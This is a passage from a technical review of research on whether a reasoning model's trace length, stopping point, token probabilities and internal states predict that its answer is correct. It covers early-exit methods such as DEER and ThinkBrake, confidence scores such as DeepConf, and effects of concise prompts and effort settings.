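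How much this matters depends on $s$. If confidence varied independently from token to token, averaging 2,048 tokens would divide its standard deviation by $\sqrt{2048}$, or about 45, and the minimum would barely fall as the trace grew. In real traces, confidence drifts slowly, staying high for some long stretches and low for others. Averaging doesn't cancel these drifts, so $s$ stays large and the minimum keeps falling.

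Mallappa tested this explanation within single traces, so differences between right and wrong answers could not affect the result. As the first part of a MATH-500 trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest-window score fell by 0.74. Shuffling the tokens, which keeps every value but destroys the drifts, reduced the fall to 0.15. The score of an artificial series with the same drifts but random timing fell by 1.10, so the drifts alone are enough to produce the observed fall.

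This mechanism doesn't apply to the 75% of answered GSM8K traces that were shorter than one window, because their score was their average confidence. Longer GSM8K traces also had lower average confidence, with a rank correlation of −0.50 between length and average confidence among correct traces. So the model did tend to be less confident throughout a long trace on those problems.

If a model's doubt makes it write more and also lowers its token probabilities, both signals measure the same doubt, and adjusting for length attributes all of the shared part to length. The test therefore shows that the confidence score adds nothing to length on these traces, which is what matters to a user who already has the length, but it doesn't show that the score is spurious. Running the test in the other direction would show what length adds to the confidence score.

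The learned score in the table's last row combines the strength of fast and slow fluctuations in confidence. It kept an AUROC of 0.601 on GSM8K (95% interval 0.543 to 0.657), so token probabilities seem to contain some information that length doesn't. Confidence varies slightly more from one token to the next in wrong traces than in right ones. Wrong traces also contain more words such as "Wait" (7.7 per thousand tokens on GSM8K, compared with 6.9 in right traces), which fits the idea that the rate of hesitation matters a little.

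These estimates are quite uncertain. Only 31 MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong answers, and the interval for the confidence score with length removed runs from 0.372 to 0.607, so the score could still carry a useful signal. The voting results are even less informative about MATH-500. A majority vote got 92.0% of the problems right, and the model found the right answer at least once for only 92.5%, so perfect selection could have gained only one problem. On GSM8K, perfect selection could have gained 7 points. Filtering produced accuracies between 87.7% and 93.3%, compared with 91.0% for the full vote, and no score was consistently ahead.

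Mallappa also simulated DeepConf's other use, which is to save tokens by cutting off traces when confidence drops too low. On MATH-500, using half the tokens of a full run, the best cutoff rule reached 88.4% accuracy, while running fewer traces reached 90.0%.

### Evidence that token probabilities add something

Fu and colleagues report much better results for DeepConf on larger models and harder problems. They generated 4,096 traces per problem, repeatedly drew 512 of them, kept the 10% with the highest confidence and took a weighted vote. With the lowest-window score, DeepSeek-8B's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0% on HMMT 2025, a maths competition with 30 problems. Averaged over 23 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.4%.

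The average includes some large losses. On AIME 2025, the same filter lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 82.6% to 77.9%. On HMMT 2025, filtering on average confidence lowered the score of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 80.3%. Fu and colleagues attribute such drops to cases where the most confident traces share a wrong answer. Each competition has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and many of the gains and losses amount to one to three problems.

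These comparisons don't include trace length as a score, so the gains could come partly from preferring short traces. The lowest-window score could favor short traces because a longer trace has more windows and so tends to have a lower minimum. That effect doesn't seem to explain the gains, since a score based only on the last 2,048 tokens, which uses a single window however long the trace is, did as well as the lowest-window score, at 84.5% on average. Length may still play a role, because long traces could end less confidently than short ones. A simple test would be to keep the shortest tenth of the same 512 traces and compare the accuracy.

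*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Its method, CDG, scores a trace by how confidence changes during the reasoning. For each question, the researchers divided 512 traces into the 256 shortest and the 256 longest, and CDG beat majority voting when run separately on each half. A preference for the shorter half therefore can't explain the gain, though length still varies within each half, possibly by thousands of tokens.

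In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict whether a trace is correct from its sequence of token confidences alone. They used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Mallappa, with 128 traces per question. Weighting votes by the network's scores, instead of taking a plain majority vote, raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. Each test set has 300 questions, so the gains are about two, one and two questions, respectively.

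The network takes up to 2,048 values, and shorter traces are padded. It could therefore learn something about length from the padding, especially on GSM8K, where most of this model's traces fit within that limit. Two analyses reduce this problem. Liu and colleagues used only traces of at least 2,048 tokens, so that every input had the same size, and the network still separated right from wrong traces better than the raw values did. They also used 64-token windows and found that those near the end of a trace were generally the most informative. Neither analysis compares traces of equal total length, and the study has no baseline that uses length alone.

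*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) summarises each trace with 30 numbers, five for each of six measures of uncertainty computed at every token. The five are the measure's averages over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to its values, and how well that line fits. A simple classifier trained on these numbers reached an AUROC of up to 0.807 on GSM8K, and up to 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens.

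The 0.807 score was for Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters, which isn't a reasoning model. On the two reasoning models, the same classifier scored 0.786 (DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen) and 0.727 (Qwen 3). For Qwen 3, average token confidence did just as well, scoring 0.728 without any training on correct answers. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, results for the five models ranged from 0.519 to 0.799.

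Grünefeld and colleagues don't report how well length alone predicts correctness on the same traces. Length could influence the classifier through the slope, since the same total drop in uncertainty gives a gentler slope per token in a longer trace, and wrong traces did tend to have gentler slopes. The 300-token result avoids this problem for traces much longer than 300 tokens, but an ordinary model may finish a grade-school problem in fewer. Each question also has only one trace, so the classifier may be identifying easy questions rather than good attempts.

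Some evidence suggests that token probabilities become more informative with reasoning training. Sharma and Chopra compared the average entropy of right and wrong answers. On GPQA-Diamond, the gap was 0.72 to 0.82 standard deviations for three models with advanced post-training. If entropy followed bell curves of equal width, a gap of this size would give an AUROC of about 0.70. For Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, the gap was 0.19 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

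One ordinary model from a different family is weak evidence for a claim about training, but the GSM8K results of Grünefeld and colleagues are consistent with that claim. Average token confidence had an AUROC of 0.491 and 0.566 for two Llama models, 0.689 for Qwen 2.5, whose training included a lot of reasoning data, and 0.703 and 0.728 for the two reasoning models. Neither comparison adjusts for length. If reasoning training makes wrong traces longer and average confidence falls with length, as it did in Mallappa's GSM8K traces, the same pattern could appear even if the probabilities held no information beyond length.

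Averaging a score over tokens doesn't guarantee that it is independent of length. In the padding experiment from *U-Space*, which used counting sequences as filler, averaged scores such as DeepConf's moved towards the value typical of such text. A trace with pages of routine arithmetic could look confident for the same reason, even if the one step that mattered was doubtful.

However, *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent relationship across models between changes in trace length and changes in confidence. It changed which short phrases models used in their reasoning, in one case making the traces considerably shorter. So the overlap that Mallappa found probably depends on the particular score, and another logit-based score could add more information to trace length.

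### Access and cost

Many users of commercial models can't choose token probabilities over length. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) report in *SELFDOUBT* that commercial interfaces to reasoning models don't provide probabilities for the tokens of the reasoning trace, which rules out DeepConf, NeuralConf and average trace entropy for these users. Some of the features that Grünefeld and colleagues use require more than token probabilities, because one of their measures depends on how the prediction would respond to small changes in the model's weights.

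The text of the trace is often unavailable too. The interfaces that Pandey and colleagues used for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only a summary of the reasoning. A summary's length depends on how the provider condenses the trace, so it isn't the trace length that Althoubi and Mallappa studied. The number of reasoning tokens would be a better measure where the provider reports it.

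Even so, length remained informative. Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, 21 combinations in all, with these average AUROCs:

| Signal | Runs per question | All seven models | Four models with full traces | Three models with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Length and stated confidence | 1 | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
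| SelfDoubt | 1 | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.720 |

Semantic entropy measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning. SelfDoubt adds stated confidence to the number of expressions of doubt divided by one more than the number of expressions of checking. Pandey and colleagues describe trace length as inconsistent across models, and it has the lowest average in this table. Adding stated confidence to length brings its average close to SelfDoubt's, and the remaining difference isn't statistically significant. SelfDoubt needs 90 sample traces from each model to build its word lists, while length needs none.

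In SelfDoubt, the counterpart to an early stop is a reasoning trace with no expressions of doubt. Such traces led to right answers 96.1% of the time, compared with a base rate of about 80%. They made up 25.4% of all traces, but this share ranged from 0.9% for Gemini to 53.3% for Claude. Gemini produced only seven of these traces, and four led to right answers.

Pandey and colleagues examined the 54 flagged answers that the grader had marked wrong and judged only eight to be real errors, which would raise the accuracy to 99.4%. They do not describe a similar check of the 1,330 answers marked right, and checking only the answers marked wrong can raise the figure but not lower it. Short traces have fewer chances to contain a hedge word, so the rule may select mainly short traces. Comparing them with equally short traces that contain a hedge would show whether the wording matters.

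A single run of an open model provides both length and token probabilities. Length is one number, while DeepConf needs the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at every position, or about 141,000 values for an average Qwen3-8B answer in Althoubi's tests. The software has already computed these values, so the extra work is mainly recording and storing them.

Agreement between repeated runs is a better confidence signal than trace length, but it takes far more tokens. For Qwen3-8B with thinking on, agreement among eight runs had an AUROC of 0.918 on MATH-500, compared with 0.868 for length, and 0.805 on the other four benchmarks, compared with 0.739. At an average of 7,066 tokens per run, the eight runs take about 57,000 tokens per question. A user could run the model once and do the other seven runs only when the first trace is long, but wrong answers with short traces would then go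 unchecked.

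## Experiments that force a stop, prevent one or read the model's internal state

Researchers can test why a model stops reasoning more directly by intervening than by comparing trace length with token probabilities on the same outputs. They can make the model answer before it would have stopped, let it continue after it has reached a right answer, or alter its internal state and see how its behaviour changes. Comparison alone can't show why the model stopped, because an easy question might lead to a short trace and high token probabilities even if certainty played no part in ending the run.

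### Two ways to force an exit

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, propose a method called DEER. It treats words such as "Wait" as possible exits, because they often mark the end of one line of reasoning and the start of another. When the model writes such a word, DEER replaces it with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a short trial answer. DEER then takes the highest probability at each of the $n$ positions in the trial answer and averages them:

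$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_v p_i(v)$$

If $C$ is above a threshold, DEER inserts the end-of-thinking token, and the model writes its final answer from the reasoning so far. Otherwise DEER discards the trial, and the model resumes reasoning where it left off.

In the pens problem, with a threshold of 0.9, the model might write "Wait" just after finding that there are 84 pens and give the trial answer "69" a probability of 0.7. DEER would then let the reasoning continue. After "84 minus 15 is 69", the probability might be 0.98, and DEER would end the trace. It would also end the trace after the mistaken "74 minus 15 is 59".

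Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, do without the trial answer. After each paragraph of reasoning, their software appends the end-of-thinking token to a copy of the text and computes the entropy of the single token that would come next. This costs about as much as generating one extra token. The software keeps a running mean $M$ and variance $V$ of these entropies $E_n$:

$$M \leftarrow (1-\alpha)M + \alpha E_n, \qquad V \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V + \alpha\,(E_n - M)^2$$

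With $\alpha$ around 0.2, the variance mostly reflects about the last five paragraphs. When the variance falls below a threshold, the software ends the reasoning. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, this reduced token use by 12% to 22% without lowering accuracy.

The rule ends the run once the entropy settles, even at a high value. If a model remains evenly split between two answers, the entropy stays near 0.7 and the run still ends. That makes sense for saving tokens, but a stop under this rule isn't evidence of confidence.

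The entropy can also come from a different model. Wang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide when to stop a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and a local 4-billion-parameter model to decide when to stop Claude 3.7. So a user without access to the main model's probabilities could still use a logit-based score if the reasoning text is visible.

### Answers that settle before the model stops

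Yang and colleagues cut reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at various points and made the model answer at each one. On AIME 2024, the model answered about 75% of problems correctly from at least one cut, and 36.7% from a cut in the first half of the trace. On MATH-500, it still solved 60.8% of the problems it had solved with full reasoning when given only the first 20% of that reasoning.

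For GPQA-Diamond, the corresponding figure was 35.1%, compared with 25% for random guessing. By the calculation behind Althoubi's guessing ceiling, only about 13% of the answers had really settled by then.

Wang and colleagues sampled 128 forced answers after every paragraph of the reasoning trace. The share of correct answers often levelled off early, sometimes in the first 10% to 20% of the token budget. So a late stop doesn't necessarily mean the model was uncertain for most of the trace.

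*GLOBE* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, from tool calling. A user asks a model to play "Bohemian Rhapsody" in the kitchen. The model writes the correct command in its first paragraph, then repeatedly confirms it until the token budget runs out, so it never issues the command. When forced to stop reasoning after 109 tokens, the model issues the command correctly. Someone who judged confidence by trace length would wrongly conclude that the model was unsure of the command.

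In *ThinkBrake*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much models lose by continuing to reason. They forced Qwen3-4B-Thinking to answer at every sentence boundary and chose the best stopping point in hindsight. Average accuracy across maths and tool use rose by 8%, with 72% fewer reasoning tokens.

However, choosing the stopping point in hindsight gives the model one chance per sentence to be right by luck. If a trace had 200 sentence boundaries, and each forced answer had an independent 1% chance of being right, the model would get at least one right answer on 87% of the questions it couldn't solve. Answers forced from the same trace aren't independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but the 8% is still an upper limit that we shouldn't expect a practical stopping rule to reach.

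### Forced exits in practice

In Yang and colleagues' tests of four distilled DeepSeek models, DEER cut the length of reasoning by 30% to 43% and raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. But the baseline for the 7-billion-parameter model looks too low. With ordinary reasoning, the model scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 and 24.8% on GPQA-Diamond, where the score is no better than guessing. Song and colleagues report 49.5% and 48.0% for what appears to be the same model. Truncation could explain the difference, and a forced exit helps any run that would otherwise end without an answer.

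In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared ten stopping methods on five models and eight benchmarks. They generated each full reasoning trace once and replayed it for every method. DEER lowered average accuracy on maths and science for all five models, by 3 to 12 points.

The effects varied by subject:

| Model and subject | No reasoning | DEER | Full reasoning |
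|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, maths and science | 46.9% | 68.6% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, code | 25.4% | 37.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, factual accuracy | 52.4% | 46.5% | 56.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, maths and science | 38.1% | 77.3% | 82.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, code | 38.5% | 52.8% | 51.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, factual accuracy | 53.6% | 59.4% | 61.1% |

On the factual questions, Qwen3.5-4B did worse with DEER than with no reasoning at all. The first 20 tokens of a program are often import statements and a function header, which the model can predict easily whether or not it has found a solution, so Nguyen and colleagues allowed 100 tokens for trial answers on code. Even that may cover only a small part of the program.

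Peng and colleagues' tests of DEER on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B allow a comparison between forced exits and the runs that DEER left alone. The second column from the right combines overall accuracy with exit counts from separate runs, so it is approximate:

| Questions | Runs that DEER ended | Right after a forced exit | Right among the other runs | Right with full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 58.9% | 77.7% | about 87% | 84.7% |
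| GSM8K | 65.4% | 95.4% | about 97% | 96.7% |
| BFCL v4 Live (tool calls) | 49.4% | 78.8% | about 76% | 81.3% |

On CommonsenseQA, the answers from runs that DEER ended early were right about 9 points less often than the rest, even though DEER ends a run only when its trial answer is confident. Either many wrong answers passed the confidence threshold, or the interruption itself caused some of the mistakes. Letting the model finish its reasoning on those same 719 questions would show which explanation is right.

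*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) comes closest to directly comparing a stop signal with a logit-based score. For Qwen3 models, which tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, DEER ends reasoning early only if confidence in the trial answer is high enough and the model then generates the end-of-thinking token itself. The researchers tested each condition as a separate rule. On MATH-500, the rule that used only the end-of-thinking token was more accurate than the one that used only confidence. They interpret the token as the model's own assessment that its answer is right. But a rule that exits later also tends to be more accurate, so the fairest comparison would be at equal numbers of tokens.

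One of Peng and colleagues' experiments seems to favour natural stops even more strongly. They ran Gemma-4-12B on GSM8K with part of their own stopping method switched off. Of 737 natural stops, 728 were right (98.8%), compared with 92 of 111 exits based on a confident trial answer (82.9%). The other 471 runs used all 8,192 tokens, and none was right.

Something else must have gone wrong in that experiment. With ordinary reasoning and the same limit, the same model got 94.3% of GSM8K right, so only about 75 answers were wrong. The model generates rejected trial answers in a separate branch, where they shouldn't affect the main trace, so switching off a stopping rule shouldn't leave 471 runs unfinished. The 98.8% is close to Nie and colleagues' 99.0%, but it may depend on whatever kept the other runs from finishing.

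### Confidence that means less after a long trace

Peng and colleagues also tested when a confident trial answer is worth trusting. They started a trial answer when the model wrote "Wait" or "Actually", or when the end-of-thinking token entered the five most probable next tokens. A trial passed if its average token probability was above 0.9. They report how many trials passed and how many both passed and were right, and dividing the second by the first gives the accuracy of the passes:

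| What triggered the trial | Passed | Passed and right | Share of passes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-thinking token in the top five | 21.1% | 16.8% | 80% |
| "Wait" | 14.7% | 8.9% | 61% |
| "Actually" | 7.9% | 4.5% | 57% |

All three rows use the same probability threshold, but a pass was right about 20 points more often when the model was close to ending its reasoning. Being close to a stop therefore helped predict correctness beyond what the trial's own confidence showed. Some of this could reflect question difficulty, since the end-of-thinking token may come up more often on easy questions.

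The share of passes that were right also fell with length, from 78% to 45% beyond 800 tokens, while the mean confidence of the trials stayed near 0.80. That mean must include trials that didn't pass, since every pass is above 0.9. After about 400 tokens, more of the trials came from "Wait" and "Actually". This explains only part of the fall, because even a group made up entirely of "Actually" trials would have been right 57% of the time if "Actually" had kept its average accuracy.

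Mallappa's test showed that a logit-based score can add no information beyond the length of a trace. This result shows that length can add information to a logit-based score, since the same confidence is less reliable late in a trace. It can't show whether long reasoning inflates confidence or whether only hard questions produce traces of more than 800 tokens. The figures are also rough. Some groups contain as few as 25 trials, and at that size the 45% would have a standard error of about 10 points.

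*U-Space* examines the converse question of how informative logit-based scores remain among answers of similar length. The researchers sorted answers into ten groups by token count and computed each score's AUROC within each group. The AUROC of length inevitably fell, from 0.686 to 0.524, because length hardly varies within a group. The AUROC of DeepConf's score fell only from 0.678 to 0.660, and that of average token entropy from 0.673 to 0.658.

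For these three models, which have 24 to 31 billion parameters, token probabilities were therefore nearly as useful after the adjustment for length as before it. This differs sharply from Mallappa's result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Part of the difference could arise because *U-Space* pools answers to different questions, while Mallappa compared attempts at the same question.

### What an inserted token leaves out

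Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that inserting an end-of-thinking token often doesn't have the same effect as the model generating it, which suggests that the token itself isn't what ends the reasoning. After an inserted token, some models kept reasoning in the space meant for the answer, then generated a second end-of-thinking token and answered properly.

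With DEER on MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B never resumed reasoning after a natural stop. After a forced exit, it rarely did so if the exit had removed less than 20% of the reasoning, but did so about 40% of the time if the exit had removed more than 90%. The length of the extra reasoning correlated at 0.67 with the number of tokens the exit was supposed to save. The model seems to have been completing the reasoning that DEER had cut off.

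With DEER, the share of runs containing a second end-of-thinking token varied widely by model, averaging 33.9% for QwQ-32B and 1.3% for Qwen3-14B over five benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues found similar variation when they searched final answers for explicit thinking markers and for words such as "wait" and "hmm". These signs appeared in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's early exits and almost none of gpt-oss-20b's. Counting words can overstate the problem, since "actually" may appear in an ordinary answer.

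Koh and colleagues then changed the model's attention, which determines how much each new token draws on each earlier one. They added a constant to the attention score of the inserted end-of-thinking token, so that later tokens drew on it more. The extra reasoning mostly disappeared. Adding the same constant to the scores of nearby tokens didn't have this effect.

Suppressing the extra reasoning lowered the distilled 14B model's accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8% on the 99 MATH-500 problems where the model had resumed reasoning, a loss of 12 right answers. The extra reasoning had therefore often been necessary on those problems. On the other 401 problems, accuracy rose from 86.3% to 89.5%, a gain of about 13 right answers.

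This is some of the best evidence that a natural stop reflects the state of the reasoning. The model generates the stop token when it is ready to move on to the answer, and the same token inserted at the wrong point may not stop it. An operator can't make the model ready to answer by inserting the token, and a model that is ready to answer may still be wrong.

Forced exits can also leave a correct answer with too little support. Nguyen and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, score how well the remaining reasoning justified the final answer. Among correct answers, forced exits scored lower than full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons. Some loss is expected from a shorter text, but even the milder methods lost 10 to 32 points out of 100 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

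### Reasoning past a right answer

The opposite intervention prevents a stop. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier technique that blocks the end-of-thinking token and adds a word such as "Wait", which encourages the model to check its answer or try another approach. If models stop when they have reasoned enough, extra reasoning should help little and might do harm.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the harm within ordinary traces by checking how often, after a forced exit gave a right answer, later exits in the same trace gave wrong ones. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate was 0.8% on AIME 2026 and 1.4% on GSM8K, but 13.3% on GPQA-Diamond. The highest rate was 20.6%, for R1-Qwen3-8B on HaluEval, which tests whether models recognise made-up information.

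These rates include sampling noise, because a model that is right 90% of the time will sometimes be right at one exit and wrong at the next. To account for this, the researchers chose exits at random and generated eight answers at each. They fitted an accuracy curve that never falls as reasoning continues, then compared the observed drops with those that sampling noise alone would produce around it. The excess averaged 1.2 percentage points and reached 3.6 for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA.

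On one TruthfulQA question, gpt-oss-20b first concluded that options A and B were both correct. It then considered a possible exception for trade secrets, wrongly dropped A, and never restored it. In about 40% of the reversals that Nguyen and colleagues examined, however, the answer written in the trace stayed the same.

An average excess of about one point is small compared with the 49-point drop from DeepSeek-R1's best length groups on MATH-500 to its longest traces. Long traces therefore probably do badly mostly because they come from harder questions or failing attempts. Stopping such a trace sooner would usually not give a right answer.

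Peng and colleagues' own method, GLOBE, illustrates how little early exits can gain on easy questions. It combines trial answers with a rule that ends a trace when successive passages keep returning to the same content. On GSM8K, its early exits gave right answers to 29.8% of the problems that Qwen3.6 got wrong with full reasoning, and wrong answers to 0.94% of those it got right. Full reasoning gets 96.7% right, so this amounts to about 13 answers gained and 12 lost. On the tool-calling benchmark, the same calculation gives about 40 gained and 76 lost.

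### The stop as a token probability

Song and colleagues' stopping rule uses the probability of the end-of-thinking token itself. At each sentence boundary $i$, let $e$ be that token and $v^*$ the most probable alternative. The rule computes the log of the ratio between their probabilities. Both probabilities have the same denominator in the softmax, so it cancels and leaves a difference between two logits:

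$$m_i = \log\frac{p_i(v^*)}{p_i(e)} = z_{i,v^*} - z_{i,e}$$

(At a sampling temperature $T$ other than 1, the difference is divided by $T$.) ThinkBrake inserts the end-of-thinking token when $m_i \le 0.1$, which means the best alternative is at most 10.5% more probable than that token.

Under greedy decoding, a model stops by itself when the end-of-thinking token is the most probable token, which is when $m_i$ falls below zero. The natural stop that Nie and colleagues call "purely behavioral" therefore happens when a logit-based score crosses a threshold. An observer who sees only the stop can tell when the score crossed the threshold, but not the size of the margin or how close the model came to stopping earlier.

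However, $m_i$ and the probability of the answer can disagree. In the "Bohemian Rhapsody" run, the trial answer had a confidence of 0.945, but the model never ended its reasoning. A stop may therefore provide information that answer confidence doesn't, even though both scores come from the same logits.

Sampling makes the stopping point partly random. If a trace has 100 sentence boundaries and the end-of-thinking token has a 1% probability at each, the model will stop at one of them 63% of the time, even though that token was never close to the most probable choice. Two runs that reason equally well could therefore stop at very different lengths. This doesn't affect Nie and colleagues' greedy runs, but it could make early stops less informative for users who sample.

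The log ratio works much better than the difference between the two probabilities. When the model spreads its probability widely, the most likely alternative token might have 6% and the end-of-thinking token 1%. The difference is only 5 points, but the alternative is six times as likely. On one set of tool-calling questions, a rule based on the difference cut Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy from 90.5% to 42.5%, while the log-ratio rule left it unchanged.

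Stopping at a near tie can still lower accuracy. On AIME 2024, the log-ratio rule cut the same model's reasoning tokens by a third, but accuracy fell from 77.1% to 67.2%. Average accuracy over six maths and science benchmarks fell from 83.7% to 79.7%. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B lost no accuracy on average, but the rule also saved fewer of their tokens (15.8% and 8.2%). The smaller model apparently came close to stopping at points where more reasoning would still have helped.

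The margin also doesn't always narrow gradually. When Peng and colleagues applied ThinkBrake to Qwen3.6 on GSM8K, it ended none of the 1,319 runs, because the end-of-thinking token remained far less likely than the best alternative at every sentence boundary they checked. The probability of stopping therefore couldn't have served as a running measure of that model's confidence on these problems.

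### Confidence inside the model

Token probabilities are the model's final output, and its internal state may contain more information. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes one way to read that state: training a small neural network on the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes at each token) to predict whether its current answer is right. Such probes don't always transfer well. In Nguyen and colleagues' audit, Qwen3.5-4B scored 30.8% on maths and science with Thought Calibration, a stopping method based on a probe, compared with 46.9% without reasoning.

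*U-Space* reads the hidden state without training on right and wrong answers. The researchers start from words that express doubt or certainty, find the directions in the hidden state that make the model more likely to produce them, and subtract the certainty directions from the doubt directions. They do this for four kinds of doubt: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They then measure how strongly the hidden state points in the resulting directions at the end-of-thinking token.

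Among answers of similar length, this reading had an AUROC of 0.663 for Gemma 4, 0.667 for Qwen3.5 and 0.676 for Magistral 1.1. These were all finished answers, so when the models stopped, their internal states still contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong. An observer can't get that information from the stop itself, because a stop looks the same whether the remaining doubt is large or small.

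The researchers also added these directions to the hidden state while the models were working. This made the models hesitant and less confident even on simple questions, so the directions have a causal effect on behaviour. The result supports part of the proposed explanation for early stops, that internal doubt leads a model to write more. Experiments would still need to show that the added doubt also delays the end-of-thinking token.

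Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied a different decision, whether to answer a question or abstain. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 factual questions with four options. They first recorded each model's confidence in its choice, then asked the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. The models behaved roughly as if they abstained whenever their confidence fell below a threshold. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did.

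To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed Gemma's hidden state. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and computed the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups. Adding this difference to the hidden state on new questions made Gemma abstain less, and subtracting it made Gemma abstain more.

The result may partly follow from how the researchers defined high confidence, which was a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. A direction that separates large gaps from small ones could push the model away from the abstain option without changing its confidence in the answer. Their analysis attributes most of the effect to probability moving from abstaining to the real answers, which is compatible with either a change in confidence or only a push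 away from abstaining.

The models' stated confidence also predicted abstention beyond what token probabilities could explain, even though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. So behaviour can reflect something that the probabilities of the answer tokens don't capture. If the same is true of stopping, an early stop could add information to those probabilities, but it might indicate the confidence the model would state rather than whether its answer is right.

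Abstaining is also a poor substitute for stopping early in other ways. Three of the four models could write at most three tokens, so they had no reasoning trace to end. A model abstains because its confidence is low, while an early stop is supposed to signal high confidence. A closer test would be to add or subtract the confidence direction partway through a reasoning trace and record whether the end-of-thinking token comes sooner or later.

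## Early stops caused by instructions, effort settings or training

Users can shorten a model's reasoning by asking for a quick answer or choosing a lower effort setting, and developers can shorten it through training. None of these changes necessarily makes the model more confident in its answer. A model might also stop early because it did not check its first answer or had no other approaches left to try.

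### Asking for a quick answer

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, ran Qwen3-14B eight times on each of 500 MMLU-Pro questions, with and without an instruction to reason very concisely and reach a usable answer quickly. They report how many runs finished reasoning within a given number of tokens and how many of those were right, which is enough to work out the PPV:

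| | Ordinary prompt | Concise instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Median trace length | 1,083 | 679 |
| Runs finished within 512 tokens | 20.3% | 36.4% |
| PPV at 512 tokens | 90% | 88% |
| Right among runs that finished between 512 and 2,048 tokens | 77% | 73% |
| PPV at 2,048 tokens | 80% | 80% |

The instruction nearly doubled the number of early stops and lowered PPV by about two points. Answers from the extra early stops were correct about 85% of the time. If the model had kept reasoning in the ordinary runs mainly because it was unsure, hurrying it should have produced many more errors. Much of the extra length of those runs therefore probably had little to do with doubt.

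The instruction did have a cost. In separate runs with room for 16,384 tokens, it lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 2.7 points.

The ordinary runs also provide some of the better evidence that early stops signal confidence. Runs that finished within 512 tokens were right 13 percentage points more often than those that took between 512 and 2,048, and neither group includes truncated runs. On GSM8K, the estimated gap was only about two points. The 13-point gap still doesn't separate the effect of easy questions from that of good attempts, because the figures pool all 500 questions.

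### Telling the model its budget

Nie and colleagues define an early stop relative to a cap that isn't in the model's input. If the input included the cap, stopping far below it might be more informative, because the model would have stopped despite having information that it could continue.

Carlon and colleagues tested a prompt that gives a token limit and asks for a strategy that suits it. On GPQA-Diamond, the prompt shortened typical traces by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit had little effect. Raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median trace only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925, and only 1.9% of traces stayed within the 512-token limit.

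The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict which of four limits the prompt had stated, using the model's hidden states. Its accuracy was 94% at the end of the prompt but 26% after 64 tokens of reasoning, when guessing would give 25%. This doesn't prove that the model loses the information, because it can still attend to the prompt. But together with the trace lengths, it suggests that for this model, a stop after 400 tokens means much the same whether the stated limit is 512 or 16,384.

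Stating the remaining budget didn't help either. The researchers took runs that had ended in a wrong answer, kept the first 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tokens, and let the model continue for up to about 24,000 to 32,000 more, in some cases with a prompt that stated how many tokens remained. This information didn't improve the result in any of the six combinations of benchmark and starting point. Across the six, 26.5% to 38.2% of continuations reached the right answer without it and 26.5% to 37.4% with it. A running countdown, or training that teaches a model to use one, might work better.

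### Effort settings

The gpt-oss models are trained to follow low, medium and high effort settings. Carlon and colleagues compared finished low- and medium-effort runs with high-effort runs on the same questions that were interrupted at the same number of tokens. The lower-effort answers were more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-120b scored 75.5% at low effort and 49.2% when its high-effort runs were interrupted.

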